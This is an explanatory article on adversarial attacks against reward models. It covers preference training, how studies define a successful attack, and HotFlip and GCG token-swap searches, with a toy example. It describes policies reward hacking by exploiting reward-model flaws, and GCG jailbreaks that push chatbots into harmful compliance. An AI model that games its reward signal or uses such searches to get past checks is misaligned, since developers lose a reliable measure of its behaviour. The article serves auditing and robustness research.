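# Adversarial examples against reward models: searching for poor text that scores highly

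## Reward models and adversarial examples: the background

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for the response's quality. Developers train language models to increase this score because people cannot grade every response that a training run produces. An adversarial example against a reward model is a text, found by deliberate search, that scores higher than a clearly better one. It may be a string of word fragments and punctuation marks, or a wrong answer with a few odd words swapped in, but a reader can see at once that it is bad.

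The term "adversarial example" comes from 2013 work on image classifiers. In 2016, AI safety researchers applied the idea to learned rewards, before anyone had trained a chatbot with them.

### From preference pairs to a score

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models, which end in a layer that gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes how developers usually replace that layer with a single row of weights. The network computes a long vector for the last position of the text, and the reward is the sum of the vector's entries, weighted by that row.

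For example, in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten openly available reward models to score one-word replies to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A small model, with two billion parameters, gave "LOVE" a score of 4.56 and "pathologist" a score of −9.25.

The training data are preference pairs. Annotators, who may be people or other language models, see two responses to one prompt and mark the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. To turn these verdicts into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for paired comparisons. It makes the probability that the chosen response wins depend on the gap between the two scores:

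P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one and r the reward model. The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed verdicts as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

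If both responses score the same, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.05 if the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the other, and rises to about 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore barely changes the weights.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt would leave it unchanged, so the 4.56 for "LOVE" is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another reply. The loss is also computed only on texts in the dataset. Both responses in a pair normally come from language models, so both are fluent attempts at an answer, and few if any pairs teach the network to rank a fluent answer above scrambled word fragments. The score it gives scrambled fragments is a by-product of training it to compare fluent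 answers.

The simplest use of a finished reward model is best-of-n selection: a language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. The more consequential use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow questions, collect preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model under training is the policy. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, write its objective in the standard form, as the average over prompts and responses of

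r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β controls the strength of the penalty. In group-based algorithms such as GRPO, which *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) takes as its setting, the policy generates several responses to a prompt and the reward model scores each one. The update then makes responses that score above a shared baseline more likely and the others less likely.

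RLHF is now only one part of a language model's training after the initial stage. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards verifiable answers, as in mathematics. RLHF is still the dominant method for training on preferences, where answers can't be verified this way and a learned score is used instead.

### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

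Language models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols from a fixed list. According to Christian and colleagues, the list has about 128,000 entries for Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for Google's Gemma. It includes word fragments in many languages, pieces of computer code, emoji, several kinds of blank space and control tokens. The word "love" with a space in front is a different token from "love" inside a longer word.

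A network first uses a table to convert each token into an embedding, a vector that typically has hundreds or thousands of entries. It then applies smooth or nearly smooth functions to the embeddings, ending with the weighted sum that gives the reward. Raising one entry of one embedding by 0.001 would therefore shift the score by some small amount. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes how sensitive the score is to every entry at every position in a single backward pass. These sensitivities form the gradient of the score with respect to the embeddings, which points in the direction in which a small move of the embeddings raises the score fastest. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, so an attacker who sees only scores can't compute it.

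Text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. No token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog", and an embedding shifted slightly along the gradient will almost never match an entry in the embedding table. An attacker could raise the score by feeding the shifted vectors straight into the network, but nobody could write the result down as text and no policy could produce it. Such vectors are useful in defence, however. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) train reward models on them, keeping each shift within a small radius. To produce actual text, an attack has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient is only a rough guide to how such a large change will affect the score. HotFlip and GCG, which researchers first used against other kinds of language model, use the gradient in this approximate way.

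An attacker cannot try every possible reply. Christian and colleagues could score every one-token reply, but Llama's token vocabulary allows some 16 billion replies of two tokens and about 10^102 of twenty. Bukharin and colleagues say that adversarial attacks, a routine robustness test for image and speech models, are harder to run on reward models partly because language is discrete.

### Two precedents from image recognition

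Pixels can change by small amounts, and so the image attacks came first. There are two of them, and the difference matters for text.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a different label of their choosing. Formally, they sought the smallest r such that f(x + r) = l, where x is the image, f the classifier and l the chosen label, with every pixel still in its permitted range. They solved this approximately, and for every network and every image they tried, they found an altered image that was hard to tell from the original by eye. After such changes, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich". Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hard to read still left a classifier right about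 half the time, while much fainter adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero. A fairly large share of the altered images also misled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the strong effect of faint changes to how nearly linear these networks are. In a weighted sum of n pixels whose weights have an average size of m, shifting every pixel by ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, increases the sum by ε·m·n. Because an image has so many pixels, the sum can change a lot even when ε is tiny. This suggested a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. On handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the full pixel range, one of their networks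 misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that fool a classifier without starting from a real picture. An evolutionary algorithm mutated images at random and kept whichever version the classifier scored highest for some class. In fewer than 50 generations, it produced images that look nothing like digits but that a digit classifier labelled as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence. Photographic categories were harder. When the algorithm mutated pixels one by one, the median confidence over 1,000 classes was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though 45 classes passed 99%. With an encoding that favours regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Following the gradient upward from a nearly blank image also produced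 mostly unrecognisable pictures that were classified with 99.99% confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that, because a classifier has to label every possible image, the region of input space it assigns to "baseball" may be vastly larger than the region that photographs of baseballs occupy. An image deep inside the larger region, far from any boundary, can get high confidence while resembling nothing in the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues called such images "rubbish class" examples, meaning inputs that a person would put in none of the categories. They also showed that finding such images can take little searching. One of their digit classifiers assigned a definite digit to 98.35% of 10,000 random-noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Finding images that it would assign to a particular class took a little more work.

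### What carries over to text

High-scoring gibberish is the text counterpart of these fooling images. The search can start from random or filler tokens and doesn't have to stay close to a real answer, so it ends out-of-distribution, far from every text in the training pairs. The same explanation may also apply, since preference pairs fix the ranking of fluent answers but leave the score almost unconstrained on a huge number of other token sequences. A classifier's confidence runs from 0 to 1, so 99.99% for white noise is plainly an error. A reward has no such scale, so it can be called too high only in comparison with another response to the same prompt. As Bukharin and colleagues point out, an attack on a reward model therefore has to produce a pair of texts, while an attack on a classifier produces a single input.

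A bad answer edited to score highly resembles an adversarial image but differs in two ways. Tamber and colleagues take the rejected response of a pair and alter it step by step until it outscores the chosen one. Like the images misclassified as ostriches, the edited answer has a real starting point, and the correct judgement of it should not change. But a reader can spot the swapped tokens, and the search can run for up to 512 steps, which may leave little of the original. The edits can also change the correct judgement. Shifting every pixel slightly does not change what an image shows, but changing one token can turn "is" into "isn't", or a wrong sum into a right one, so that the answer deserves its higher score. Anyone counting successful attacks needs a separate judgement of quality to rule this out.

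Adversarial edits to text can still matter when they are visible. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) urged researchers to look beyond imperceptible changes, and gave malware as an example. A malicious program that gets past a detector has succeeded whether or not it resembles a harmless program. A reward model is in a similar position to the detector, because nobody reads most of what the policy writes during training, and a bad response therefore only has to get past the reward model.

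### Early warnings, and the policy as a searcher

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists ways an agent might collect reward without doing what its designer wanted, a failure known as reward hacking. One source of this failure is rewards that refer to abstract concepts, because these concepts may have to be learned by neural networks, which have adversarial examples. A learned reward over many input dimensions might also take pathologically high values along at least one of them. The paper describes the relation between a learning system and its reward function as adversarial and lopsided, since the learner may be powerful while the reward function is static and cannot respond. As one remedy, it proposes but does not implement making the reward function an agent too, which would search for situations that the learner rates highly but a person would rate poorly.

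Two years later, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike and colleagues (2018) named adversarial inputs as one possible route to reward hacking, but noted that many of these inputs may be out of an agent's reach. An attacker can usually feed an image classifier any pixels, whereas an agent in a game has to produce what the reward model observes through its own actions. A language model loses most of this protection because the reward model reads the response that the policy writes, and the policy can in principle write any sequence of ordinary tokens.

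Hendrycks and colleagues argued that if one network defines a learned measure of value and another maximises it, the second can score higher by finding and exploiting errors in the measure, much as an attacker finds adversarial examples. They therefore wanted learned rewards to be adversarially robust and developers to test them regularly for exploitable loopholes.

A policy in training is a maximiser of this kind. Best-of-16 selection searches over 16 texts, and a reinforcement learning run searches over far more. Each update also makes high-scoring texts more likely, so each batch builds on the last. Tamber and colleagues therefore treat the policy as an adversary that adapts to the reward model. In some respects it is a weaker searcher than a person with the reward model's weights. In the usual set-up it receives only the scores of its own texts, it has no gradient of the score with respect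 to its tokens, and the KL penalty lowers its reward for straying from the kind of text its starting model would write. Scrambled tokens have a minute probability under any fluent model, so a policy may never sample such a string and therefore never learn to repeat it. But it makes a great many attempts, and it needs only some flaw in the score that text close to fluent can exploit. How much the strings found with gradients should worry anyone who trains a language model depends on whether a policy could find them, or milder texts that exploit the same flaw.

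## What counts as a successful attack

### Why a score needs a rival

As noted above, a reward has meaning only beside the score of another response to the same prompt, since adding a constant to both leaves the loss unchanged. The constant can be any term C(x) that depends on the prompt x but not on the response, because it cancels out of the gap:

[r(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + C(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

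The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states and proves this as a proposition. For example, these two reward models fit one preference pair equally well:

- Model A: chosen 4, rejected 1, gap 3, loss 0.05
- Model B: chosen −96, rejected −99, gap 3, loss 0.05

C(x) can take a different value for every prompt, and preference data can't reveal it. Training a policy can't reveal it either, because two reward functions that differ only by such a term have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective, as proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

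Developers can fix the zero point by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shifted its reward model so that answers written by its human labelers scored 0 on average. The same shift applies to every prompt, so scores may still be high on some prompts and low on others. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) needed a stronger fix because it combined several reward models, and the minimum or median of their scores is meaningless if each has its own C(x). Its training objective therefore includes a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero.

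Published scores show how far the zero points can differ between reward models. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts as its baseline. Those answers average +17.48 on a Skywork reward model built on Llama and +8.12 on the version built on Qwen. On the Llama version, GPT-5's answer to a question about the worst thing about being a graduate student scores +28.75, so a gibberish reply to that question that scored +20 would be above GPT-5's average but below its answer to the same question.

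Ratios of scores are also unreliable, because adding a constant to every score changes them. One of the paper's attacks averages +33.64, which the paper describes as nearly double the GPT-5 average of +17.48. If 100 were added to every score, the averages would be 133.64 and 117.48, and the first would be only about 14% higher. The difference would still be 16.16, which under the Bradley-Terry formula corresponds to odds of about ten million to one that the gibberish is the better answer.

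### Four criteria

Tamber and colleagues count an attack as successful when an edited rejected response outscores the chosen one. They take their responses from the RewardBench 2 benchmark, using prompts with one chosen and three rejected responses. Before attacking, they discard every prompt on which any of their models already ranks a rejected response above the chosen one, so that every success is due to the edits. When they instead insert an unrelated sentence into the chosen response, they use a looser test and count any rise in its score as a success.

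Bukharin and colleagues define success as a disagreement between the reward model under attack and a trusted "gold" judge that stands in for human values. For two responses to the same prompt, the criterion is

r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂) while gold(x, y₁) < gold(x, y₂)

If the two responses are nearly equal in quality, a trivial disagreement between the attacked model and the gold judge can meet the standard criterion by chance. The paper adds a stricter criterion, which measures each score in standard deviations from the average for responses by the starting model. The attacked model must score the text above that average, and the gold judge must score it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. The paper equates this cutoff with the bottom 5% of responses, but it would be the bottom 2.5% if the scores followed a normal distribution. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms,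 met the standard criterion on 18.8% of test prompts and the strict one on none. The strict criterion needs numerical gold scores. Human and language-model judges compare pairs instead, and for them the paper uses only the standard criterion.

Zhang and colleagues count a response as successful if it scores above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) studies process reward models, which score each step of a worked solution. The attacks start from wrong solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. An attack succeeds if adding tokens to a wrong solution raises its score, with no comparison to a rival answer. Scores from the Skywork models in the study have some meaning by themselves because they estimate the probability that a solution will succeed, so 0.95 for a wrong solution is an error. But a rise from 0.32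 to 0.39, which the added tokens produced on the larger Skywork model, may not lift a wrong solution above a correct one. The Qwen model in the study looks for the first wrong step instead, and the paper warns against comparing its scores with Skywork's.

### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

Suppose that, for some prompt, a reward model gives 17 to GPT-5's answer, 9 to the benchmark's chosen response, 5 to the starting model's average response and 4 to a rejected one. An attacker edits the rejected response into a text that scores 6, and a gold judge rates it far below average. The attack succeeds by the strict criterion of Bukharin and colleagues and counts as a rise for Tiwari and colleagues. It fails the criterion of Tamber and colleagues, which a score of 10 would meet, and that of Zhang and colleagues, which would require more than 17.

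The studies also differ in how much searching they allow and in what they count.

| Study | Score to beat | Search allowed | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamber and colleagues | Benchmark's chosen response | Up to 512 steps per text, 256 candidates per step | Share of 300 edited responses (100 prompts) |
| Bukharin and colleagues, strict form | Starting model's average response | A trained attacker writes 4 texts per prompt, and the one with the largest disagreement between two reward models goes forward | Share of 128 prompts |
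| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5's answer | A trained attacker writes 8 texts per prompt, and all of them count | Share of 800 responses (100 prompts) |
| Tiwari and colleagues | The same wrong solution without the added tokens | 1,000 optimisation steps for one token sequence | Average score over 8 solutions, then over 8 new ones |

Tamber and colleagues report a 95.3% success rate for gradient-guided swaps against their undefended reward model, and Zhang and colleagues report 97.6% for one of their attacks without gradients. These figures don't show which attack is stronger or which reward model is weaker. Comparisons within one study are sounder, but they can still depend on the search budget. When Tamber and colleagues attacked a defended and an undefended search model with a quarter of the steps and of the candidates per step, the defence looked much more effective than with the full budget.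 They therefore also report the average number of edits an attack needs, which still distinguishes two models when nearly every attack succeeds.

### How each study knows that the text is bad

The simplest way to judge quality independently of the attacked model is to start from a text already known to be bad. Tiwari and colleagues can do this with some confidence because competition problems have known answers. They also attach the same tokens to all eight solutions, so the tokens can't be correcting any particular one.

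Tamber and colleagues rely on the benchmark's labels, which is less secure. A "rejected" response may be only slightly worse than the chosen one. Their filtering removes pairs that a reward model ranks differently from the label. This probably removes some mislabelled pairs, but it does not guarantee a wide gap in quality. Edits can also improve a text. The researchers acknowledge that many swaps proposed by a masked language model, a network that suggests words to fit the surrounding text, may be valid in context.

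One of the paper's examples illustrates the problem. The prompt asks for a guide to building a generator of racial slurs, the chosen response is a refusal, and the rejected response is an eight-step guide. After 195 such swaps, all from the sixth step onwards, the guide outscores the refusal. Some of the rise in score was deserved, because the edited part now contains instructions to make the generator almost useless and ends with broken sentences saying that sharing such material is dangerous and illegal. But the refusal is still the better response, because the first five steps are intact.

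A gold model removes the dependence on labels. In the synthetic experiment by Bukharin and colleagues, a reward model with 70 billion parameters relabels the training pairs, a smaller model learns from those labels, and the large model then judges the attacks. The large model is right by definition within that experiment, but it is a doubtful measure of real quality. Elsewhere in the paper, Bukharin and colleagues attack the same large model and find that it can give high scores to long responses with gibberish in the middle. Its score for a very strange text is no better grounded than the smaller model's. The experiment therefore shows only that the two models disagree, and a text that fools both would count as a failed attack.

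For their attacks on existing reward models, Bukharin and colleagues used people and language models as judges. Four annotators, who did not know which attack had produced which text, compared 50 pairs per method and could call a pair equal. DeepSeek-R1 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 compared pairs from 128 prompts in both orders, and a preference counted only if it held in both. The verdicts were far apart:

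| Attack and target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker against the 70-billion-parameter model | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| TextFooler against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model | 20% | 56% | 2% |

The paper cautions that language-model judges may greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed, because the attacks may fool the judges too. The first row is consistent with this, but in the second row DeepSeek-R1 counted nearly three times as many successes as people did, so a model judge can err in either direction. I trust the human figures most, but each is based on only 50 pairs and has a standard error of five or six percentage points.

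Zhang and colleagues used no judge. They print examples and describe them: fragments in several languages, repeated strings of code, and no story where the prompt asked for one. Inspection is enough for texts like these because any reader would see that they are poor. It is weaker evidence about all 800 responses, and it would not work for milder attacks, where the text is fluent but contains a wrong fact or omits a step.

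*RubricArmor* (2026) includes a quality check in its definition of a successful attack. It concerns rubrics, the lists of criteria a verifier uses to grade a response, rather than the usual reward models. The attacker writes a response and identifies a specific defect in it. The attack succeeds only if the response gets full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect is present and substantially lowers the quality. Checking for a named defect is easier than deciding which of two odd texts is better, and reward-model studies could use the same check.

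### Why random tokens are needed as a control

Gibberish could outscore a good answer for two reasons. The reward model might give high scores to almost anything unlike its training data, much as one of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifiers confidently labelled random noise. Or it might give low scores to nearly all gibberish and high scores to a few rare sequences that only a search will find. In the first case the search is unnecessary, and a policy could find the weakness by chance. A study has to score random tokens as well to tell the two cases apart.

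Zhang and colleagues tested sequences of 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. On the Llama-based reward model, these averaged −3.42 and never beat GPT-5's answer. On the Qwen-based one, they beat it 1% of the time. The attack itself takes fluent text from a language model and replaces every token according to a fixed table, so the researchers also had to rule out that this scrambling alone produced the high scores. Before any training, the scrambled texts averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, and 9 out of 800 (1.125%) succeeded.

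A fair control should allow as many tries as the attack, so the best of eight attack texts should be compared with the best of eight random ones. Uniformly random tokens are still easy to beat, because successful gibberish often repeats a few fragments many times and random sequences don't. Shuffling the tokens of a successful text would be a harder test, since it would show whether the score depends on their order or only on their presence.

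For edited answers, the equivalent control is a series of random edits made without selecting any by score. The simple typing errors and word swaps that Tamber and colleagues test are not such a control, because the search keeps the highest-scoring variants at every step.

### Who the attacker might be

The attacker most relevant to RLHF is a policy in training. Group-based algorithms such as GRPO reinforce a response when it scores above the average of the policy's own responses to the same prompt, and subtracting that average also cancels C(x). A bad text can therefore do damage without outscoring GPT-5. The strict criterion of Bukharin and colleagues comes closest to this condition because it compares the text's score with the starting model's average. The policy must also be able to write the text, which none of the four criteria tests.

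Another possible attacker is a person or company that supplies candidate answers. Bukharin and colleagues note that developers also use reward models to select training data and moderate responses, and a supplier may want a poor text to pass. Tamber and colleagues describe the same motive in web search, where advertisers or propagandists plant passages designed to rank highly. A supplier has to beat the competing answers, so it is sensible to compare the poor text's score with that of the chosen response or GPT-5's answer. The supplier can use the reward model's gradients if the model is openly available, and otherwise has to rely on scores or guesses. Gibberish is of little use if a person reads the selected texts.

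An auditor attacks a reward model to find its faults before anyone relies on it. Auditors usually have the weights and don't need the text to be fluent. Tiwari and colleagues use their gradient-based attack to establish the worst case, and separately train policies to see what happens when only the scores are available. For an auditor, a rise in the score of a wrong solution is already informative, provided that random tokens don't produce the same rise. A failed attack is harder to interpret, since a longer search might have succeeded.

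## Swapping tokens along the gradient

With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, an attacker can change a single token in a 200-token response in about 25.6 million ways. Measuring the exact effect of one swap requires a forward pass, which means running the reward model on the edited text. Testing every swap would therefore take 25.6 million forward passes for the first edit alone, and an attack may need hundreds of edits. HotFlip estimates the effects of all these swaps from one forward pass and one backward pass.

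### The HotFlip estimate

Suppose that token a stands at position i and the attacker is considering token b in its place. Call their embeddings e_a and e_b, and let g_i be the gradient of the reward with respect to the embedding at position i. If the embedding moves by a small displacement d, the reward changes by about d · g_i, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Replacing a by b moves the embedding by e_b − e_a, so the estimate is

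r(text with b at i) − r(text with a at i) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g_i

This estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, which ignores curvature and assumes the reward has the same slope everywhere as at the current text. The error grows roughly with the square of the distance between the old and new tokens' embeddings, and that distance is never tiny. A token with a distant embedding can get a very large estimate because the formula multiplies the slope by the distance, but estimates for distant tokens are also the least reliable.

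One backward pass gives g_i at every position, so each candidate requires only one more dot product. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, points out that the alternative is a forward pass for every possible swap.

The method comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who attacked a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. They represented each character as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Changing a to b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated rise in the classifier's loss J is

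∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

This is the same formula in different notation. A network obtains an embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by its embedding table, so the derivative for entry b equals e_b · g_i.

Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday switched the classifier's label from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. For attacks with several changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues used beam search, keeping 10 partly edited texts at each step and continuing from all of them. By changing at most 10% of the characters, they made the classifier choose a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts. A greedy attacker that tried random character changes without the gradient did much worse.

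Whole words were harder to swap because the meaning had to stay the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech. With one or two swaps, they found 41 successful examples, 2% of the sentences that a sentiment classifier had labelled correctly. An attacker who edits a bad answer to fool a reward model can drop these limits, because the edits may change or destroy the answer's meaning as long as the answer stays bad.

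### A toy reward model

A very small example shows how the estimate can mislead. Take five tokens with two-number embeddings: "the" (0, 0), "thus" (1, 1), "zx" (3, 0), "sorry" (−1, 0) and "Paris" (0.5, 0.5). A response consists of two tokens. Let s be the sum of their embeddings, with entries s₁ and s₂, and let the reward be

r = s₁ + s₂ − 0.5 · s₁²

Suppose that the prompt asks for the capital of France and that the right answer in this tiny language is "the Paris", which scores 0.875. The gradient is (1 − s₁, 1) at both positions. The search starts from "the the", where the reward is 0 and the gradient is (1, 1). Replacing either "the" gives these results:

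| New token | Estimated change | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| zx | +3 | −1.5 |
| thus | +2 | +1.5 |
| Paris | +1 | +0.875 |
| sorry | −1 | −1.5 |

The estimate ranks "zx" first, but "zx" lowers the score. In this model, the estimate is off by exactly half the square of the change in s₁, so the error is 4.5 for "zx" and 0.5 for "thus".

An attacker who always made the swap with the highest estimate would move to "zx the", which scores −1.5. The gradient there is (−2, 1), and the highest estimate is +8, for replacing "zx" with "sorry". The result, "sorry the", also scores −1.5, and the highest estimate is again +8, for changing "sorry" back to "zx". The search would alternate between these two texts forever and never return to its starting score.

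Now suppose the attacker takes the two candidates with the highest estimates and scores both exactly. "Thus" scores higher than "zx", so the search keeps "thus the", which scores 1.5. The gradient is now (0, 1), and the best estimate is +1, for changing the remaining "the" to "thus". The exact gain is only 0.5, but no other swap gains more. The result, "thus thus", scores 2.0, which is higher than the right answer's score, even though it contains no answer. Another round would give an estimate of +1 for changing a "thus" to "sorry", but the attacker would reject that swap because the resulting text scores exactly 1.0.

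The gradient is therefore useful for making a short list of swaps, and choosing among them requires scoring each one exactly. A good swap has to be on the list, but the gradient doesn't have to rank it first.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, already combined the estimate with exact scoring. According to *White-to-Black* (2019), one drawback of HotFlip is that it learns nothing from one text that would help with the next. Wallace and colleagues looked instead for a short sequence that would cause a chosen error when placed in front of any input. They began with the word "the" repeated, averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs and used it to pick the top k replacements for each position. They then ran a beam search from left to right, ranking the sequences by their actual loss on the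 batch.

One of Wallace and colleagues' triggers, "zoning tapping fiennes", reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They excluded sentiment words from the search because adding a word like "amazing" could trivially make a negative review look positive. Attacks on reward models have a similar problem, since some edits raise the score by improving the answer.

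GCG, short for greedy coordinate gradient, comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They used it on chatbots, to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The objective was the probability of a compliant opening, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". To attack a reward model, one substitutes the reward for that probability:

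1. Run the reward model forward and backward on the current text to get the gradient at every position open to change.
2. For each of these positions, list the k tokens with the highest estimated gain.
3. Make B copies of the text. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
4. Score all B copies exactly, with B forward passes.
5. Continue from the copy with the highest reward, and repeat the whole procedure T times.

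Zou and colleagues explain that the ideal would be to evaluate every single-token substitution and make the best one. GCG approximates this with a practical amount of computation. In step 2 it can leave out the term e_a · g_i, which is the same for every replacement at position i and so doesn't affect their ranking.

*Talking Nonsense* (2024) used GCG to study gibberish prompts. It optimised 20 tokens with k = 256, B = 256 and T = 1,000, so the lists contain 5,120 swaps in each round and GCG scores 256 of them, or 5%. GCG picks these swaps at random, which spreads them over positions and over each list. This is sensible when the top of a list is as unreliable as "zx" in the example.

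Step 5 takes the best of the B copies even if that copy scores lower than the current text. This can help the search escape a local maximum, but the final text may not be the best one found, so the attacker should keep a record of the highest-scoring text.

The gradient only supplies candidate swaps, so an approximate gradient can replace the exact one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass in GCG with a small learned predictor, which estimates the gradient from the network's internal activations during the forward pass. The method still scores the candidates exactly.

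The search can change a few tokens at the end of an answer, a passage in the middle or, as in the next section, the whole answer.

### Costs and dead ends

Step 4 takes most of the computing time. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set B to 512 in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, so each round took 512 forward passes for scoring and only one forward and one backward pass to draw up the lists. A round took 9.2 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot on one A100 graphics processor. At that rate, the usual 500 rounds would take about 77 minutes for one harmful request.

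To speed up GCG, Zhao and colleagues scored all the candidates with a much smaller model, GPT-2, and a random sample of them with the large model too. The more closely the two models' rankings of the sample agreed, the fewer of GPT-2's top-ranked candidates they rescored with the large model. This made GCG 3.5 times faster, or 5.6 times when combined with simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a worse text. A small reward model could screen candidates for a large one in the same way if the two rank edits similarly.

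A second limit is that a search that changes one token at a time can get stuck at a local optimum, a text that no single swap improves. Suppose the toy model also gave a bonus of 20 to the exact text "zx zx", which would then score 8. From "thus thus", which scores 2.0, changing either token to "zx" gives −3. Every route to "zx zx" passes through a text that scores 0 or less, so a search that accepts only improvements would never reach it.

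Large networks may produce many such cases. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, compares ways to estimate how rarely a language model produces a particular token. Two of them sample inputs that make the token more likely. The first method chose each input token separately, by its average linear effect according to the gradient. The second proposed swaps much as GCG does, then used the model's actual output on the whole text. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. ARC believes that larger models are harder to approximate as linear functions and depend more on combinations of tokens. However, the largest model tested had only four layers, so this is weak evidence about a reward model with billions of parameters.

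Nobody knows the highest score a real reward model can give, so it is hard to tell how far short a search has fallen. A different task provides a rough measure. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a language model's exact input from its output, so they knew that a perfect solution existed. On random inputs of up to ten tokens, their method found it 79.5% of the time. The comparison included GCG, and the next-best method had a quarter of that success rate, so GCG succeeded at most about a fifth of the time. Their method periodically restarts the search from new random values to escape local optima.

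Recovering one exact input is much harder than finding a text that outscores a rival answer, because a vast number of texts may do so. Local optima are therefore a smaller problem for an attacker than for an auditor who wants to conclude from a failed search that no such text exists.

### Tokens that change when they become text

A search over tokens can also find a sequence that the tokeniser would never produce from text. The same characters can often be split into tokens in several ways, but the tokeniser follows fixed rules. Suppose a search finds a high score for "z" followed by "x" as separate tokens. Written as text, they become "zx", which the tokeniser may encode as one token with a different embedding and a different score. Some tokens represent only part of a character in a non-Latin script and decode to readable text only if the right token follows.

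Ebrahimi and colleagues avoided this by attacking a model that reads characters, which do not merge. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that read word fragments, and noted that these posed challenges earlier work had not handled. The simplest remedy is to turn each candidate into text, tokenise it again and discard it if the token sequence has changed. This leaves fewer usable swaps but ensures that the score belongs to a text that someone could submit.

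Whether the retokenisation check is necessary depends on how the answer reaches the reward model. If someone submits the answer as text, only the score after retokenisation matters. But a policy in training produces tokens, and if it shares a vocabulary with the reward model and the training code passes the tokens on directly, a sequence can earn its reward even if retokenisation would change it.

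### Gradient swaps against two simpler kinds of edit

Tamber and colleagues compared gradient-guided token swaps with edits that need no gradient. They attacked a 3-billion-parameter reward model that they had built from Llama 3.2 and trained on two public preference datasets, without any defence against attacks. The attacker had to raise the scores of 300 rejected answers from RewardBench 2 above those of the chosen answers.

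All the attacks used the same beam search. It keeps 16 versions of the answer and makes 16 variants of each, 256 in all. After scoring every variant exactly, it keeps the best 16 texts, up to 8 of which may be carried over from the previous step. Unlike GCG as Zou and colleagues wrote it, this search can't lose its best text. It runs for up to 512 steps, so it can score about 131,000 variants of a single answer.

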